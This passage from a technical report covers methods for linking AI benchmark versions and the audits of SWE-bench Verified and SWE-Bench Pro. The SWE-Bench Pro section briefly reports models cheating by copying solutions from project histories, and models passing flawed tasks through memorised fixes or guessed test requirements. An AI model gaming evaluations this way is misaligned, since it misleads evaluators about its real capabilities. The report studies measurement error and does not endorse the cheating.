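The same formulas work when the versions share AI models instead of anchor tasks. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) divides large benchmarks into subsets that are quicker to calibrate. Every model has attempted every question, so the models link the subsets.

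### Matching curves instead of averages

With real data, the differences between anchor difficulties are never all equal, and a single badly estimated task can distort an average or a standard deviation. Two other methods compare the tasks' whole curves, which show the probability of success at each level of ability. Both methods search for the values of *A* and *B* that minimize the mismatch between the old curves and the new curves converted to the old scale.

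The Haebara method squares the gap between the old and new curves for each anchor task, then adds the squares over all tasks and ability levels. The Stocking-Lord method first adds up the anchor tasks' curves, which gives the expected number of tasks solved at each ability level, and then squares the gap between the old and new totals. A task that looks too hard can therefore cancel one that looks too easy under Stocking-Lord, but not under Haebara.

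Briggs applied three of the methods to the same simulated results. The last column, added here, shows where each would place a strong test-taker with an ability of 2.0 on the new scale.

| | *A* | *B* | Converted ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-mean | 0.71 | 0.58 | 2.01 |
| Mean-sigma | 0.51 | 0.45 | 1.48 |
| Stocking-Lord | 0.67 | 0.49 | 1.83 |
| True values | 0.80 | 0.50 | 2.10 |

All three are close to the true shift, but mean-sigma badly underestimates *A* and places the strong test-taker more than 0.6 too low. As Briggs explains, a few easy anchor questions had extreme difficulty estimates in the new calibration, which inflated the spread. One question's difficulty was −0.9 in the old calibration and −3.3 in the new one. Dropping the two most extreme questions would raise the mean-sigma estimate of *A* from 0.51 to 0.68.

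This weakness matters for AI suites because new models solve nearly all of the easiest old tasks, and a task's difficulty is hard to estimate when almost every model solves it. An error in *A* also distorts scores most when they are far from the average, as the strongest models' scores are. A developer with few models would probably do better to assume that *A* is 1 and estimate only the shift, unless it has clear evidence of a stretch like the one in METR's time horizons.

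Another option is to fix the anchor tasks at their old difficulties while calibrating the new version, which puts the new estimates directly on the old scale. With this method, Briggs got an average of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.71 for the second group, about as good as the best of the three conversions. *Growing Pains*, by Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, uses the same method to add new benchmarks to a collection. Evaluators can also calibrate both versions together in one step, an approach that extends to many benchmarks at once.

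### How many anchor tasks to keep

The usual advice is to keep at least 20 anchor questions, or 20% of the test. Moses traces it to a 1971 chapter by the psychometrician Angoff. *The stability of IRT parameters under several test equating conditions* (Weber, Becker and colleagues, 2026) attributes a stricter version to Coffman, also from 1971, with a minimum of 20 questions or 20% of the test, whichever is more. It describes such figures as rules of thumb with few empirical studies behind them.

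The studies Weber and colleagues cite suggest that somewhat fewer anchor questions can be enough. In one, with 45 unshared questions, anchors of 10 to 30 questions all worked well, but an anchor of five did not. In another, anchors of 12, 20 and 30 questions on a 60-question test gave similar results. These were school-style tests with many test-takers, but AI developers have to estimate task difficulties from far fewer models. In Weber and colleagues' simulations, a larger share of anchor questions made up for some of the precision lost when tests were short. Treating ten as a safe number therefore seems unwise for AI developers.

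The rule is demanding for suites of agent tasks because they are small. Twenty anchor tasks would be half of Cybench and 22% of Terminal-Bench, which has 89 system administration tasks according to the Stanford AIMS Lab. Extra runs can't make up for having too few anchor tasks.

*Rating the Raters* (2026) shows a problem with using a single anchor. It compares how people and language models rate comments on questions such as sentiment, respect and dehumanization. To put the two sets of question difficulties on one scale, it shifts the human difficulties so that the sentiment question matches. The hate speech question is then lower on the scale for language models than for people, and the dehumanization question is higher. Because the gap between human and model difficulties varies by question, a different anchor would have given a different shift, and the calculation provides no way to tell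 which shift is right.

A developer can use one set of anchor tasks to link version 1 to version 2 and a different set to link version 2 to version 3. If the first shift is 0.6 and the second is 0.4, the developer adds 1.0 to version 3 abilities to convert them to the version 1 scale. Examiners use such chains partly because questions leak, and a question that appears in only two versions has less time to leak.

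### Why anchors should resemble the whole suite

Linking through anchor tasks assumes that the gap between old and new models is the same on the anchors as on the whole suite. Suppose a hacking suite is half web tasks and half cryptography, and the old and new versions are equally hard. New models beat old ones by 20 percentage points on web tasks and 4 on cryptography, so they are 12 points ahead overall. If every anchor is a web task, the developer sees a 20-point gap on the anchors but only a 12-point gap between the full scores. The developer would wrongly conclude that the new version is 8 points harder and add 8 points to the new models' scores.

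The anchors should therefore match the suite's mix of content and, roughly, its average difficulty, although Moses notes that they don't need the same spread of difficulty. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) adds that whoever revises a benchmark should choose shared tasks or models that cover the whole range of earlier scores.

*Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) describes a procedure that developers could borrow to choose which tasks to keep, although it was designed to pick a small subset of questions for scoring models, not for linking versions. The procedure sorts the questions in each content group by difficulty, divides them into up to four bands and picks some from each. Each chosen question then counts for its share of the band. For example, with 16 web tasks in four bands of four, a developer could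 keep one task from each band and count it four times.

### What happens if only the hardest tasks remain

Developers have a good reason to keep only their hardest tasks, since the others no longer separate the newest models. But old models may have failed nearly all of those tasks, and failures at that level reveal little about how strong the old models were. In IRT, the information that one result gives about a model's ability is

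$$a^2 P(1 - P)$$

A task with a discrimination of 1 gives 0.25 units of information about a model's ability if the model solves it half the time, and about 0.05 if the model solves it 5% of the time. It therefore takes about five of the harder tasks to learn as much as from one task that the model solves half the time.

*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) avoids part of this problem by keeping an anchor question only if at least one of its reference models succeeds on it between 20% and 80% of the time. It also warns that ability estimates become imprecise for models outside the range that the reference models cover, and it generates new questions near the limit of what such models can do. The most useful tasks for linking two generations are hard for old models and fairly easy for new ones. If the old models have an ability of about 0 and the new ones about 2, the old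 models succeed on a task of difficulty 1 about 27% of the time and the new ones about 73%.

Choosing tasks because old models failed them can also make it look as if models have improved when they haven't. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 40 tasks and the developer runs each task once. The model fails about 20 tasks, and the developer keeps only those as anchors. The old model's score on the anchors is 0%, but a new model of the same ability would solve about half of them. The effect is less extreme in real suites because tasks differ in difficulty, but the error is in the same direction because old models failed some of the seemingly hardest tasks by chance.

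The developer can avoid this by using separate runs to choose the anchors and to score the old model. If it has eight stored runs of each task, it can use four for each purpose. It could also choose anchors by something other than model results, such as how long each task takes a human expert.

### Repaired tasks are new tasks

When a developer fixes a broken grader or a confusing description, the task keeps its name but its difficulty changes. If the task stays among the anchors, the effect of the repair will appear in the linked scores as progress by the models.

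Suppose the old grader for task 4 in the five-task example had rejected many correct answers, and that fixing it makes the task 2.0 easier. The task's difficulty in the new calibration would then be −1.5 instead of 0.5. The average new difficulty would fall from −0.2 to −0.6, so the shift would rise from 0.6 to 1.0. This one repair would lead the developer to place every new model 0.4 too high on the old scale. If the developer had instead made the task harder by closing a loophole, the new models would look too weak.

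A repaired task should therefore get a new identifier and a new difficulty, estimated from the models that attempted it after the repair. It still counts towards the new version's score but isn't used to link the two versions. The main exception is a task where only the grader changed. If the developer regrades the old models' stored answers, the task can serve as an anchor because both old and new models have results on the repaired version. A task can also remain an anchor after a correction that affects neither the model's work nor its grade, such as a new estimate of how long people need to complete it.

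A new harness can change all the tasks at once, so if only the new models use it, any gain from the harness will look like greater capability in those models.

A large suite can treat repaired tasks as new and still have enough unchanged tasks for linking. METR's January 2026 revision left at least 102 of the original 170 tasks unchanged. A developer that removed five of its 40 tasks and repaired 16 would have only 19 unchanged tasks left, just below the usual minimum for linking.

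### Calibrating with few models

IRT was built for large groups of test-takers. Recommended minimums are typically 500 for the two-parameter model and 1,000 for the three-parameter model. Weber and colleagues simulated what happens with fewer. They linked three test forms of 20 to 80 questions through anchor questions and compared the estimates with the true values, repeating this 1,000 times for each of 400 combinations of conditions. The results for each condition are averaged over all the others.

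| Test-takers per form | Correlation with true discrimination | Correlation with true difficulty | Correlation with true ability | Typical error in difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 31.5 |
| 50 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 18.5 |
| 100 | 0.47 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 3.5 |
| 500 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.4 |

The true difficulties had a standard deviation of 1, so a typical error of 31.5 makes the estimates worthless. An error this large probably comes from a minority of runs with wildly wrong estimates. Weber and colleagues conclude that samples of 25 or 50 are unacceptable and that 100 may be enough in some cases.

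They also judge that the choice of linking method makes little difference. That seems too favorable to mean-sigma, since the typical error in ability was 23 with that method and 1.2 with a version of Haebara's method. The simulations covered only the two- and three-parameter models. The Rasch model has fewer parameters to estimate, so it should work better with small samples, but the simulations don't show how much better.

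AI results also differ from school results in ways other than sample size. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) points out that benchmarks usually have far more questions than exams, and that the abilities of AI models may be skewed or fall into clusters. The paper compares four estimation tools on simulated results based on six widely used benchmarks, under three IRT models and 18,000 sets of conditions. Two of the tools are classical statistical methods, marginal maximum likelihood and Markov chain Monte Carlo. The other two are variational inference, which is a faster approximation, and a neural network of a type proposed in *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025).

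The classical methods could become impractical on large benchmarks. The faster tools that could handle them sometimes gave unreliable rankings and task estimates when there were few models or when abilities didn't follow a bell curve. A hacking suite with 40 tasks is small enough for the classical methods, so its developer has little reason to risk using the faster tools. But a slower method can't make up for having too few models. Truong and Koyejo drop any question that fewer than 30 models have attempted, which would exclude every task in Anthropic's Cybench results for four models.

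Discriminations are especially hard to estimate from so few models. Suppose the two strongest of four models solve a task and the two weakest fail it. The best-fitting curve is then a vertical step between the two pairs, so the estimated discrimination is infinite. Software such as py-irt can avoid this with a built-in assumption about which values are plausible, but the estimate then depends largely on that assumption. A developer could also test open-weight models, but those that fail nearly every task would add little information.

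More complicated IRT models make the problem worse. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) tried to fit models with two abilities to 15 benchmarks. It checked the results with R-hat, a statistic that is close to 1 when repeated calculations settle on the same answer. For 14 of the 15 benchmarks, the worst R-hat was 1.48 or more, so the difficulty estimates weren't stable enough to use.

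A developer with only a handful of AI models can use the Rasch model and run each anchor task many times. Under the Rasch model, the gap in log-odds of success between two AI models should be the same on every task, so each anchor task gives its own estimate of the gap in ability. If the old model solves one task in 30% of runs and the new model in 50%, the gap is about 0.85. On another task, success rates of 60% and 78% give nearly the same gap. If both models solve a third task in 40% of runs, the gap is zero, and with enough runs this difference from the other tasks is unlikely to be chance. A single shift then doesn't describe the difference between the two models, and the developer can check whether the tasks with small gaps have something in common, such as requiring cryptography.

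## Subsets, from SWE-bench to SWE-bench Verified and after

If a developer only removes tasks from a suite, every task in the new version is an anchor task. If a model has task-by-task results on the long version, the developer can compute its exact score on the short version without a statistical link, by dropping its results on the removed tasks. Estimating a long-version score for a model that took only the short version is harder, because the model has no results on the removed tasks.

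OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) gives an example of the easy direction. It lists a pass or fail for each of 11 scenarios in which a model attacks a simulated computer network. GPT-5.2-Codex, the model released with the card, passed eight (72.7%), and the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed nine (81.8%). Two of the scenarios were new. Both models passed seven of the other nine, so the apparent decline comes entirely from one new scenario.

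### Four ways to cut a suite

Evaluators usually cut a suite to save money. *SWE-bench Verified Mini* is a random sample of 50 of the 500 software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified. According to the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), running Claude Opus 4.1 on those 50 cost about $1,790, so all 500 would have cost nearly $18,000.

If *w* is the share of tasks that the developer keeps, then

$$S_{\text{long}} = w\,S_{\text{kept}} + (1-w)\,S_{\text{removed}}$$

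The developer knows *w* and the score on the kept tasks. The assumptions it can make about the removed tasks depend on how it chose them.

| Cut | Example | Link from the short version to the long one |
|---|---|---|
| At random | SWE-bench Verified Mini | The short score estimates the long one, with a known margin of error |
| By difficulty | Only the medium and hard tasks | Biased, unless the developer can estimate pass rates at each level of difficulty and reweight them |
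| By quality | SWE-bench Verified | Depends on how often the model passes faulty tasks |
| By what runs | 34 of the 40 tasks in CVE-Bench, a hacking suite | Upper and lower limits, which are close together if few tasks are missing |

After a random cut, the removed tasks are on average as hard as the kept ones. If the developer keeps *n* of *N* tasks and the model passes a share *p* of them, the standard error of the estimated full score is about

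$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\cdot\frac{N-n}{N-1}}$$

Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54% on the 50 tasks, with a standard error of 6.7 points. Its score on all 500 could plausibly be between 41% and 67%. OpenAI's much cheaper o4-mini also scored 54%, but a tie on so few tasks is weak evidence that the two models are equally good.

But random choice of tasks can't explain every gap. OpenSWE-32B's developers reported that it scored 62.4% on all 500 tasks, but *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) measured 44.0% on a subset of 100 and attributes the gap partly to the different sets of tasks. If those 100 were a random sample, the standard error would be 4.3 points, and the 18.4-point gap is more than four times that. Either the subset was unusually hard or most of the gap comes from something else, such as the harness.

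Selecting tasks by difficulty shifts the score in a predictable direction. Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, ran only the medium and hard challenges of its hacking suite on GPT-5.2-Codex. The model averaged 80% on the challenges about finding and exploiting software flaws. Its average would almost certainly have been higher with the easy challenges included, so comparing the 80% with an earlier model's average over all levels would underestimate progress.

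### How OpenAI cut SWE-bench to 500 tasks

The original SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task gives the model a project's code and a description of a problem that the project's developers later fixed. The model edits the code without seeing the tests that will grade its changes. Some of those tests failed before the developers' fix and must now pass, and others check that nothing else has broken. Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* that one run of the whole suite could cost over $8,000, even with a limit of $4 per task.

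SWE-bench Lite, an early subset, has 300 tasks chosen by rules that favoured self-contained fixes, which made the subset easier than the full suite. In August 2024 the best score was 20% on the full suite and 43% on Lite.

OpenAI used SWE-bench to help judge how well its models could act autonomously, and suspected that faulty tasks were causing it to underestimate them. In one task, the tests required a warning whose exact wording the original developers had chosen in a discussion the model couldn't see. OpenAI hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks out of the 2,294. Three people rated each task from 0 to 3 for how vague its description was and how likely its tests were to reject correct solutions. If anyone gave a 2 or 3, or flagged another major problem, OpenAI discarded the task.

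This removed 68.3% of the tasks. Reviewers flagged 38.3% for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests, so at least 31% had both problems. About 539 tasks remained. OpenAI kept as many as possible of the tasks that would take a developer over an hour, then drew the rest at random to reach 500. To produce SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI therefore removed tasks mainly for quality, along with a small number of shorter tasks at random.

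OpenAI then ran GPT-4o on the 500 tasks with several harnesses. The best one, Agentless, scored 33.2%, compared with 16% on the original suite.

### Separating impossible tasks from hard ones

GPT-4o's score would have risen whether OpenAI had removed impossible tasks or merely hard ones. To tell which it had done, OpenAI grouped the tasks by difficulty, using its reviewers' estimates of how long each fix would take a developer, and compared scores within each group. The following example uses invented numbers.

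| | Pass rate, short tasks | Pass rate, long tasks | Share of short tasks | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original suite | 30% | 5% | 40% | 15% |
| After removing mostly long tasks | 30% | 5% | 80% | 25% |
| After removing impossible tasks, half of each band | 60% | 10% | 40% | 30% |

Removing long tasks changes the mix of difficulties but not the pass rate within each difficulty band, as OpenAI found in SWE-bench Lite. Removing impossible tasks raises the pass rates within bands. OpenAI found this in SWE-bench Verified, most clearly in the two easiest bands, which had the most tasks.

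The check shows that the mix of difficulty can't explain the whole rise, but the mix did change. Reviewers estimated that 22.2% of the original tasks would take over an hour, compared with 9% of Verified (45 of 500). OpenAI's review therefore removed about 88% of the longer tasks and only 63% of the shorter ones. If GPT-4o solved none of the longer tasks in either version, the change in mix accounts for about 3 to 5 points of its 17-point rise, depending on which version's pass rates one uses. If it solved some of them, the change in mix probably accounts for less.

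The bands are also wide. A 20-minute fix and a 50-minute fix fall in the same band, so the reviewers may have removed the harder tasks within each band too. Scale AI, which made the later suite SWE-Bench Pro, objects that removing ambiguous problems makes a benchmark less like a software developer's real work. If handling vague requests is part of the ability an evaluation is meant to measure, removing vaguely described tasks changes what the benchmark measures as well as its difficulty.

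### How many of the removed tasks could GPT-4o pass?

GPT-4o's two scores also give a rough estimate of how it did on the tasks that OpenAI removed. The following is this report's own calculation. OpenAI's reviewers passed 31.7% of the tasks. If GPT-4o would have scored 33.2% on all of those, they contributed 0.317 × 33.2 = 10.5 points to its score of 16% on the original suite. The other 5.5 points came from the removed tasks, which made up 68.3% of the suite:

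$$S_{\text{removed}} = \frac{16 - 0.317 \times 33.2}{0.683} \approx 8\%$$

GPT-4o therefore passed about one in twelve of the removed tasks, so not all of them were impossible. If they had all been impossible, its 16% on the original suite would have corresponded to 50.5% on Verified (16 divided by 0.317), far above its actual score of 33.2%.

The calculation assumes that the 500 tasks represent all 539 that passed the review. OpenAI favoured the longer tasks when it chose the 500, but it left out only 39, so allowing for this changes the result by about a tenth of a point.

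A more serious assumption is that the same harness produced both scores. OpenAI helped build a more reliable environment for running the tests, and it ran each harness only once, with default or closely documented settings. If GPT-4o would have scored 30% on Verified under the conditions of the original score, the estimate for the removed tasks rises to 9.5%. With a score of 36%, the estimate falls to 6.7%, which is still well above zero.

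Some of these tasks were solvable, which is unsurprising because OpenAI deliberately made its filter strict. If each reviewer independently flagged 10% of good tasks by mistake, all three would approve only 73% of good tasks, and OpenAI would discard the other 27%. A model can also pass an unfair test by guessing what it requires.

The 8% applies only to GPT-4o, so it can't link the two suites for other models. Suppose a stronger model scores 60% on Verified. If it also passes 8% of the removed tasks, its score on the original suite would be 24.5%, but if it passes 30% of them, the score would be 39.5%. To narrow that range, somebody would have to run a few stronger models on a sample of the removed tasks.

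### One name, several numbers of tasks

Developers have also made smaller cuts to SWE-bench Verified without changing its name. According to *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by the research institute Epoch AI, OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5, while Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for later models. Epoch uses 484, leaving out 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its machines, for instance because their tests need network access.

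The formula for the long score gives limits on how much such cuts could change a model's score. The long score is lowest if the model would fail every missing task and highest if it would pass them all. This table shows the limits for a model that scores 60% on the short version. Three of the subsets in the table are from OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex card.

| Suite | Tasks used | Reason for the cut | Possible full score |
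|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 489 of 500 | What runs | 58.7–60.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified (Epoch AI) | 484 of 500 | What runs | 58.1–61.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (GPT-5) | 477 of 500 | What runs | 57.2–61.8% |
| CVE-Bench, attacks on web applications | 34 of 40 | What runs | 51–66% |
| PaperBench-10, replicating AI research papers | 10 of 20 | Less than 10 GB of external data | 30–80% |
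| MLE-bench-30, machine learning competitions | 30 of 75 | Data size, running time, interest and diversity | 24–84% |

For SWE-bench Verified, the real effect of the 16 missing tasks is probably much smaller than the maximum possible effect. Epoch calculates that they could change a score by at most 3.2 points, and only if a model passed all the other tasks and failed all of these. But 11 of the 16 have been solved at least once on another public leaderboard, so most are solvable. Without the 16 tasks, GPT-5 Mini's score on that leaderboard would change only from 59.9% to 59.8%.

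The limits for MLE-bench-30 and PaperBench-10 are too wide to link them to the full suites. OpenAI chose the 30 competitions partly for being interesting and diverse, and nobody can calculate a margin of error for that kind of selection. OpenAI can still compare its own models on these 30, but a reader can't compare those scores with another developer's result on all 75.

A change of harness can affect scores far more than 16 missing tasks. In February 2026, Epoch upgraded its tools, environments and token limits, and scores rose significantly. It gave the upgraded evaluation a new version number, reran key models, and now shows only the new results in its default chart. This breaks the series, but the models run on both versions can be used to link the old and new scores.

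### The 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to early 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures were due to limits of the models or flaws in the suite. OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently over 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each task.

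They found serious flaws in 82 of these 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one task required a function called `get_annotation`, but its description didn't give that name. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. The remaining seven had other problems.

OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks, so those tasks had been in the training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning included when the project had introduced it. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the suite and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

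Treating the 82 flawed tasks as impossible would not correct the old scores, because at least one model has passed most of them. By September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a leaderboard page, listed Claude Opus 5 at 97%, or 485 of 500 tasks. If the flawed tasks were impossible, no model could score above 418, or 83.6%. Even if Claude Opus 5 passed all 418 other tasks, it must also have passed at least 67 of the flawed ones. Models may have memorized those solutions or learned to guess what the tests require, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

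Removing the 82 tasks would create a different problem, because OpenAI looked for flaws only where o3 tended to fail. Auditing failures can reveal tests that reject correct solutions, but not tests that accept wrong ones, since those produce passes. Suppose a model passes 400 of the 500 tasks, including 10 of the 82. Without those 82 tasks, its score rises from 80% to 93.3% (390 of 418). Now suppose that 36 of its passes on the 362 unaudited tasks came from wrong solutions that weak tests had accepted. With those tests repaired, the score would be 84.7% (354 of 418), so auditing only the failures would have overstated it by almost nine points.

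Removing tasks because o3 failed them also favours o3, since it raises o3's score by more than that of an equally good model that failed different tasks. A developer that wants to correct scores for several models should audit a random sample of all tasks, or at least a sample of passes as well as failures. The 59.4% of audited tasks with flaws isn't an estimate for the whole suite, because OpenAI picked the tasks most likely to have problems. The flawed tasks it found make up 16.4% of the suite, which is already more than Epoch's earlier estimate of 5–10%, and the audit didn't cover the other 362 tasks.

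### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro has longer tasks from more varied software projects, with 731 tasks in its public set. At its launch, the best models scored about 23% on it, compared with over 70% on Verified. Within eight months the best score had risen to 80.3%, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. OpenAI then audited this suite too. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI reviewed in two ways. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the suite), and teams of five engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's final estimate was that about 30% of the suite is broken.

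OpenAI responded on July 8, 2026, by withdrawing its recommendation of the suite, less than five months after making it, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

If 30% of the tasks were impossible, no model could score above 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, so we can't correct for the broken tasks by simply dividing scores by 0.7, which would give that model 115%. It passed about 587 tasks. The engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, so by their count it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. By the agents' count, it passed at least 56 broken ones.

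This is partly because a broken task can be too easy as well as too hard. Some of the tests barely checked the requested feature, so an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers labelled weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the suite, and the agents did so in 4.1%. Some models also cheated. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, had already dropped the suite because models were copying solutions from the projects' histories.

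The total still limits what the best model could have scored on the sound tasks. If it passed all 249 broken tasks, it passed 338 of the 482 sound ones, or 70%. If it passed only 105 broken tasks, it passed every sound one. Its corrected score could therefore be anywhere from 70% to 100%, and someone with its results on each task could calculate it. That score would still depend on the filter, because nobody reviewed the 445 tasks the filter didn't flag.

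In September 2026, Scale AI released a second version with 642 validated public tasks, according to the vendor Morph. That is 89 fewer than before, although OpenAI had judged at least 200 broken. Unless Scale AI added new tasks, it must have kept many of those OpenAI had judged broken, either because it repaired them or because it disagreed with OpenAI. If it repaired them, the new version isn't a true subset of the old one, and only the unchanged tasks can link the two. Terminal-Bench, the suite of system administration tasks, has the same problem. Version 2.1 still has 89 tasks, but its developers revised 28 of them, which leaves 61 that can link it to the earlier version.

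Scores on Pro also differ by harness and task set. Morph lists the model Muse Spark 1.1 at 61.5% on Scale AI's public set and 51.5% on a private set of commercial software. A reader who compared the two scores without noticing that the task sets differ might think the model had got worse.

### Predicting the full score from a few tasks

Evaluators can also use a few informative tasks to predict a model's score on the whole suite. They fit the predictor to results from reference models that have already taken every task. This can work well on question-and-answer benchmarks. *metabench* (Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues, 2024) used results from over 5,000 models to reduce six benchmarks from a combined 28,632 questions to 858. The short version reproduced scores on each benchmark with a typical error of 1.24 points. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* describes a similar reduction from over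 5,000 safety questions to 75.

Agent suites have fewer tasks and far fewer models with complete results. Duan and colleagues predicted scores on SWE-bench, Lite, Verified and Pro from 10% of the tasks, with 14 to 70 models per suite. They extended an IRT model with summaries of how earlier models had approached each task, and their predictions were off by 4.1 points on average.

All these tests hold back some models from the same pool that supplied the reference models, but a developer may need to predict the score of a new model that is stronger than all its earlier ones. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks. They first split the models at random, then used the weakest half as reference models to predict the scores of the top 30%. Each method used at most 50 questions per model. These are the average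 errors of four of the methods, in percentage points.

| Method | Similar models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on a random sample | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| IRT | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Random sample with a correction (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Regression was one of the best methods for models similar to those it was fitted on, but one of the worst for stronger models. Using 200 questions instead of 50 reduced its error on stronger models only to 11.1 points, while the error of the plain average fell to 2.0. Adding questions doesn't correct a relation learned from weaker models. Regression also pulls predictions towards the average, which makes it unsuitable for equating and is probably part of the reason it did poorly on stronger models.

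The plain average doesn't use other models' results, so it works equally well for both groups. The corrected average, AIPW (augmented inverse propensity weighting), uses them only to adjust for an unrepresentative sample. Suppose a model passes 60% of a random 50 tasks from a suite of 500. Its predicted pass rate, based on the other models' results, is 55% on those 50 tasks and 58% on the other 450, so the sample seems slightly harder than the rest. The method adds 90% of the 3-point difference, because 90% of the tasks are outside the sample, and estimates a score of 62.7% on the full suite. If the predictions are poor, the adjustment helps little or not at all, but the estimate is still based on the model's actual results.

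In *BayesAME*, Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues (2026) challenge the pessimistic conclusion. They predicted the scores of the ten best models on each benchmark, using weaker models as references and leaving out the next 20% to create a gap in ability. Their own method and several others still beat the plain average. This partly agrees with the earlier paper, in which Zhang and colleagues found that AIPW beat the plain average for stronger models on 18 of 19 benchmarks. The two papers disagree over whether it helps to choose the questions carefully instead of at random.

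The new results suggest that it does, provided there are enough reference models to tell the questions apart. Cordero Encinar and colleagues had between 44 and 448 models per benchmark, and their method reverts to random selection when too many questions have identical results. A developer with four reference models and one pass-or-fail result per task can distinguish at most 16 patterns, so in a suite of 500 tasks, most would have the same results as many others. Random selection is still the sensible choice for that developer.

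When an agent has attempted very few tasks, a record of what it did can help predict its benchmark score. Johnson and Helm (2026), in *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces*, had a language model summarize each attempt, then compared the summaries with those of earlier systems. Combined with IRT, this comparison predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified from a single random task with an average error of 8.1 points, compared with 12.7 for IRT alone. With 20 tasks, the errors were 4.3 and 4.8, so the summaries added little. For each prediction, they excluded all systems built on the same model family as the one being predicted. This is a stricter test than a random split, but the reference systems could still include stronger and more recent models from other families.

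Prediction therefore looks most useful for versions of a model that the developer has already tested in full, such as successive training snapshots. For a new model that may be stronger than all its predecessors, running the whole suite is safer. If that costs too much, the developer can run a random sample and publish its margin of error. The developer should also label any predicted score as a prediction, because anyone who later used it as a common model's result to link versions of the evaluation would be relying on tasks the model never attempted.

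## Putting many versions and benchmarks on one scale

The links described so far join two versions at a time, and even a chain of them uses only what neighbouring versions share. An evaluator can instead put all the results into one table of models against tasks or whole benchmarks, and estimate every ability and difficulty on a single scale. Most of the table can be empty. The evaluator can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models connect the tests they did take.

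The connections between parts of the table matter more than its size. If no model or task connects two parts, the software will usually still print a score for every model, but the distance between the two groups of models will come from the software's built-in assumptions rather than from any result.

### What new results do to old scores

An evaluator can add new results in two ways. Joint calibration, also called concurrent calibration in psychometrics, re-estimates every ability and difficulty from the old and new results together. Fixed-parameter calibration keeps the old tasks' difficulties fixed and estimates only the difficulties of new tasks and the abilities of new models.

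Suppose every benchmark follows the Rasch model and benchmark 1 defines the zero of the scale. Model A scores 50% on benchmark 1 and 10% on benchmark 2, so benchmark 2 seems to be 2.2 logits harder. Model B takes only benchmark 2 and scores 50%, so its ability is 2.2. Then model C takes both and scores 60% and 20%, which implies a gap of only 1.8 logits. If both estimates of the gap count equally, the two methods give these results.

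| | Before model C | Joint calibration | Fixed-parameter calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of benchmark 2 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Ability of model A | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Ability of model B | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Ability of model C | – | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Joint calibration lowers B's published score by 0.2, even though nobody has rerun B. This change is an improvement if the first estimate of the gap was too large. But the evaluator now has to republish the whole series, and a reader who compares B's old 2.2 with C's new 0.5 is mixing two scales.

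Fixed-parameter calibration keeps the published scores unchanged, so the evaluator only has to add C to the list. However, any error in the first difficulty estimate also remains. If benchmark 2 is actually only 2.0 harder, every later model that takes only benchmark 2 will score 0.2 too high. This is a serious risk for a new and difficult suite, because its first difficulty estimates often come from a few models that solved almost nothing.

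Habba and colleagues tested how much accuracy an evaluator loses by freezing the parameters of earlier questions. They used results from 395 models on six question-and-answer benchmarks, and from 428 models on MMLU, a general knowledge test whose 57 subjects they treated as separate datasets. They added the datasets one at a time. At each step they picked representative questions from the new dataset as permanent anchors, estimated the parameters of those questions while keeping all earlier parameters fixed, and predicted how well other models would do on the full dataset.

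With 100 anchor questions per dataset, the predictions were off by 2 to 3 percentage points on average, and the error did not build up as more datasets were added. Fixed-parameter calibration was almost as accurate as joint calibration. On the six benchmarks, the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.94 for both, compared with 0.91 for a plain average over random questions. With 25 anchors per dataset, it was 0.88 for fixed-parameter calibration, 0.89 for joint calibration and 0.82 for the plain average.

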